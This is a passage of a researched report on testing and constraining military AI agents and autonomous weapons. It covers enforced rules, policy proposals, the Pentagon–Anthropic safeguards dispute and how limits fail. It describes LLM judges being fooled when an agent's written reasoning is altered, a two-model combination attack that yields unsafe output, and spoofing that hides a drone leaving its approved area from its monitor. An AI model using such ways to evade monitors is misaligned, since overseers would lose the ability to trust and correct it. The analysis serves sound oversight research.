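Because AI agents weaken the assumptions behind published test methods, Richard and colleagues think testers can support only narrow claims about them, and only once certain methods mature. The table applies four such claims to an agent that helps plan supplies:

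| Claim | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for a stated role and setting | It may suggest routes for one brigade but not plan strikes | Wartime conditions are harder to list than road conditions |
| Testers can spot bad steps behind a good-looking plan | They notice that a plan used last week's positions | Someone has to judge every step |
| Software enforces certain rules | It blocks any order to move a screening unit until an officer approves | A rule covers only what people can define exactly |
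| Testers know how much results vary between runs | 100 runs from the same start give similar plans | A good average can hide erratic behaviour in one situation |

Enforced rules are probably the most useful way to restrict the task in the near term. A separate program checks each action before the agent carries it out, so testers can examine the rules without predicting everything the agent might try. The agent could still make a poor plan that breaks no rules.

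Judging every step is harder. A second language model can do it quickly, but in the first expert-labeled benchmark of such judges, none did well on every type of task. Changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%, so an enemy who can influence what the agent writes might fool the judge. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploring and sorting cases than to certification.

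A narrow claim about one agent may also fail when it works with others. In one experiment, an attacker combined two models that each complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests, and together they produced unsafe results 43% of the time. The attacker chose how to combine them, so the 43% rate is not an estimate for a military team of agents, but it is a good reason to retest the whole team whenever a new agent joins. Many of the proposed methods are new, and nobody has validated them under the conditions of military command.

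### Who wants which limits

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed restrictions resembling a tester's list of factors. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. States would also limit where, for how long and on what scale people use these weapons, keep them away from civilians, and require supervisors who can intervene and switch them off.

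The Red Cross bases these proposals on law and ethics, but they would also make testing easier. Keeping the drone away from civilian vehicles would remove one of the five remaining factors and cut the 1,024 combinations to 256. Allowing only targets that are military by nature would exclude pickup trucks, which fighters and farmers both drive.

Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others. They also asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers, because the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent. In September 2026, states agreed on a text about autonomous weapons, but it is not legally binding, so a government that prefers looser limits can keep them.

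The Pentagon wants to keep the option of using completely autonomous systems. Revised guidance seen by Bloomberg suggests that faster wars and enemy AI may require them, although it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. These statements are compatible because the official described current practice, while the guidance is about what future wars may require.

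A supplier can also impose limits, and in early 2026 this led to a public dispute. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring companies to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. It excluded the weapons partly because it considered current models not reliable enough.

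The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

In June, the White House memorandum made the government's position policy. Under it, no company may have the ability to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The government has its own reliability argument, because a model that its supplier can switch off during a battle has an extra way to fail.

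The two sides disagree about whether the models are reliable enough and whether a company or an elected government should set the limits on their use. Tests cannot settle the second question, but they could help with the first if someone specified the weapon, its limits and an acceptable failure rate. A language model that fails tests as an all-purpose weapon controller might still pass them for a much narrower task.

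A contract that bans "fully autonomous" weapons also needs to define them, or the two sides may sign it with different weapons in mind. Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not "fully autonomous" ones. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### How the limits can fail

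An enemy who learns a system's limits can try to exploit them. If the drone may not fly near villages, tank crews will park in villages. If it depends on satellite navigation, a false signal that shifts its calculated position by 500 metres can take it out of its approved area while the monitor still shows it inside. In a letter about the new directive, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an accident, so adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause one.

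Limits on where a drone may attack still help against an enemy who exploits them, if the drone switches to a safe state, such as holding fire, when it crosses them. Tanks can then escape the drone by hiding in a village, but the villagers are not attacked by a machine that nobody tested there. The army can also keep the exact limits secret, at least until the enemy works them out from which targets the drone ignores.

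Friendly commanders can be just as hard to keep within limits, and sometimes they have good reasons to exceed them. Crews adapted the GBU-12 bomb for use against moving vehicles by controlling where they pointed its guiding laser. A strict ban on new uses would have prevented this valuable improvement.

But those crews could watch the target and correct their aim. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to laser-guided bombs that an operator guides by hand. An autonomous drone tested only on parked tanks would have no crew to correct its aim at moving ones.

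The directive requires commanders to use autonomous weapons consistently with their design and testing. A quick way to get new tests would make this rule easier to follow. Adding target speed as a sixth factor creates 3,072 new combinations, which require about 919,000 runs at 299 runs per combination. The simulator could finish them in 15 minutes, and the army could then confirm some of the results with live flights.

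Detecting when the system has left its limits is also error-prone. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar scenes but also flags 5% of familiar ones. In 10,000 scenes, 200 of them unfamiliar, it gives 180 correct warnings and 490 false ones. Almost three in four warnings are false, so operators may start to ignore them. The detector also misses 20 unfamiliar scenes. If the drone fails in half of those, its overall failure rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. In a winter campaign where 2,000 of the 10,000 scenes are unfamiliar, the detector would miss 200, and the same calculation gives a rise of 1 percentage point.

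Given the National Academies committee's doubts about such detection, 90% may be optimistic. Armies can partly avoid the problem by choosing limits that simple instruments can check. They can enforce a rule against flying after four o'clock with a clock, but to enforce a rule against unusual scenes they need another learned model, which may be wrong about the same pictures as the first. The White House memorandum's definition of robustness is harder to meet because it includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, which tests inside the limits cannot show.

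### Whether a narrow system is worth fielding

A system can be safe because it hardly ever does anything. If each of the drone's four weather limits rules out one day in five, and the four are independent, it can fly on

0.8^4 = 41%

of days. An enemy with a weather forecast will move its tanks on the others. Directive 3000.09 recognises this trade-off: minimising failures, in its definition, means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's goals, not avoiding all risk by never engaging a target.

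The drone may still be worth having if soldiers have other weapons for cloudy days, or if it frees analysts for harder work. An army can measure this by recording how often units wanted the drone but couldn't fly it because of its limits, and what they did instead.

Narrow systems are most valuable when the enemy cannot avoid the conditions they are built for. To hit a ship, a missile must enter the small area that the ship's gun covers. But a tank crew that knows the drone needs clear weather can avoid it by waiting for fog.
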